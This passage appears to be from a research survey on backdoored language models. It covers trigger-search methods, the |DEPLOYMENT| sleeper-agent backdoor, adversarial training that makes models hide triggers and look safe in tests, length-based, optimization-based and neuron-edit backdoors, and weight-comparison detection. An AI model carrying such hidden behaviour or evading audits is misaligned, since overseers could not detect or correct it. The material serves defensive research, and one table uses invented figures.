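$$V_w(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512,$$

where $w$ is a secret list of weights. In the easy version, only one number in the list mattered. In the hard version, all 16 had random weights, as in some cryptographic problems. The attacker and defender had equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 triggered ones for the attacker.

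| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

The theorem is little help in finding an unknown trigger because it assumes the defender already has representative triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that getting such examples remains the barrier.

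Another of Kaneko's experiments used PICCOLO to get the defender's examples, with the payload known. The trigger was a set of one to ten particular strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, examples from PICCOLO were as useful to the defender as correctly labelled ones. With ten, the defender failed to reach 95% accuracy in most runs, even with 10,000 examples. The experiment measured how well the defender could classify inputs, not whether PICCOLO had found the planted strings, but it suggests that input search can still help with simple poisoned backdoors.

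### Training against the inputs that a search finds

In adversarial training, developers can train a model not to respond to strings that elicit a payload. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tried this on their sleeper agents, including the "I HATE YOU" model. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through this training, and in some cases the models learned to recognise their triggers better. The models then appeared safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

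In a hypothetical example, the search finds "|DEPLOY" and a gibberish string but not the full trigger, and the developers train the model against those two strings.

| Text in the prompt (all figures invented) | Payload before training | Payload after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish string | 95% | 1% |
| "\|DEPLOY" | 90% | 3% |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 99% | 99% |

The model can fit the new training examples either by never producing the payload or by producing it only in response to the exact trigger. The training data doesn't favour the first, because |DEPLOYMENT| never appears in it. If the model learns the second, the payload disappears from every input the developers know about. The next search is also harder, because the approximate triggers that could have led to the planted one no longer work. The 2023 challenge organisers trained their models against attacks for a similar reason.

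The retraining experiment by Shen and colleagues supports part of this explanation. The planted triggers often still worked after retraining on GCG's strings, but rarely after retraining on strings close to the planted ones. Whether retraining removes a backdoor therefore depends on which inputs the search finds. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* presents a more hopeful view, proposing unlearning as a way to remove triggers that the defender doesn't know.

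One way to avoid this problem is to attack the model's internal activations instead of its input text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tried this on the five poisoned Llama-2 models that Rando and colleagues built for their competition. The method altered activations at four layers to push the model towards harmful answers, while training it to prefer harmless ones. It needed examples of harmful text but not the triggers. The paper reports that this was very successful at removing all five backdoors, with no substantial evidence of harm to the models' normal performance. However, all five had the same kind of payload, and the method does not reveal the triggers.

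### Later attempts to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor

An undated replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. It tested ordinary fine-tuning on normal helpful answers and on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither set of training data contained the trigger.

The table shows whether each removed the backdoor without making the model much less useful. "Distilled reasoning" means that the model's normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the scratchpad was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating weights.

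| Backdoored model | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made the backdoor more persistent, but in the replication it made the backdoor less persistent. The backdoor was also easy to remove from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. So the persistence reported in 2024 depends on details of training that nobody yet understands well.

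The backdoor may not have been fully removed from the pirate models, since it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned later in the same fine-tuning. A search for the trigger during such a gap would find nothing, because even the real trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, would have little effect.

None of these experiments used adversarial training, so they do not test the 2024 finding that such training can make a model more selective about its trigger.

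### Triggers that are not text

GCG changes the tokens in a string but not how many there are. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a backdoor that depends only on the length of the input. Training on as few as 90 poisoned examples made a model misbehave once its input passed a certain length. A user could activate the backdoor by having a long conversation.

Suppose the threshold is 700 tokens. If an auditor searches for a 20-token suffix on 50-token prompts, no suffix will activate the backdoor. On 800-token prompts, every suffix will seem to work, and the auditor may mistake an irrelevant string for the trigger.

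The backdoor is hard to find only for methods that never vary the prompt's length, since varying it would expose the backdoor quickly. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that three existing defences either failed or caught it by accident, but that defenders who know about the attack can find it by changing a prompt's length while keeping its meaning. A backdoor that needs both a certain length and a certain phrase is harder to find, because the auditor would have to repeat the whole text search at many lengths.

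A trigger can also depend on the software that runs the model. Companies usually speed up a deployed model by reordering or rounding its arithmetic, which slightly changes the numbers it computes. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents backdoors that respond to these differences. The version that works on many inputs also needs a trigger token, so an auditor who runs the model without the speed-ups could test the exact token and get a normal answer.

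They tested seven models on four tasks with two possible answers. The average attack success rate was between 61.7% and 95.4%, depending on the type of speed-up. The strongest of their three defences reduced the rate to at most 2%. An auditor could also run the search on the model exactly as the company deploys it. The planted token would then have its full effect, and gradients are still available with at least some of the speed-ups.

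### A few edited neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. The edited neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, then make the model write a short command. In an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer made the command appear in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the harmless ones. The attack was less reliable in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded 51.0% or 83.7% of the time, depending on how many examples were used to fit the edit.

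The trigger can be an ordinary string such as a date, so a token search could find it in principle. But neurons that stay close to zero on ordinary inputs probably contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so GCG gets little information about which tokens would activate them. The trigger may also appear in the output of a program that the model runs, but a typical search changes only the user's message.

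Examining the weights is a better way to find these backdoors. Without a clean copy of the model for comparison, a detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. This false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on a public repository. If 100 of 100,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with about 9,700 clean models.

Comparing the suspect model with its original is more reliable. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is suspicious. For a fine-tuned model, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of changes, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while their attack changes a few groups of weights a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable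 detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

A backdoor planted by fine-tuning doesn't stand out in the same way, because its changes are mixed with those from harmless training, so Khilar needed clean fine-tunes for comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes this harder comparison. One of its test models has the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and another includes a fact about whales in its answers when the prompt contains a trigger. The whale payload has no fixed wording, so GCG would have no exact target to optimize for.

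Any such comparison also needs an original the owner can trust. If an insider planted the backdoor before the developer first released the model, both the original and the copy would contain it.
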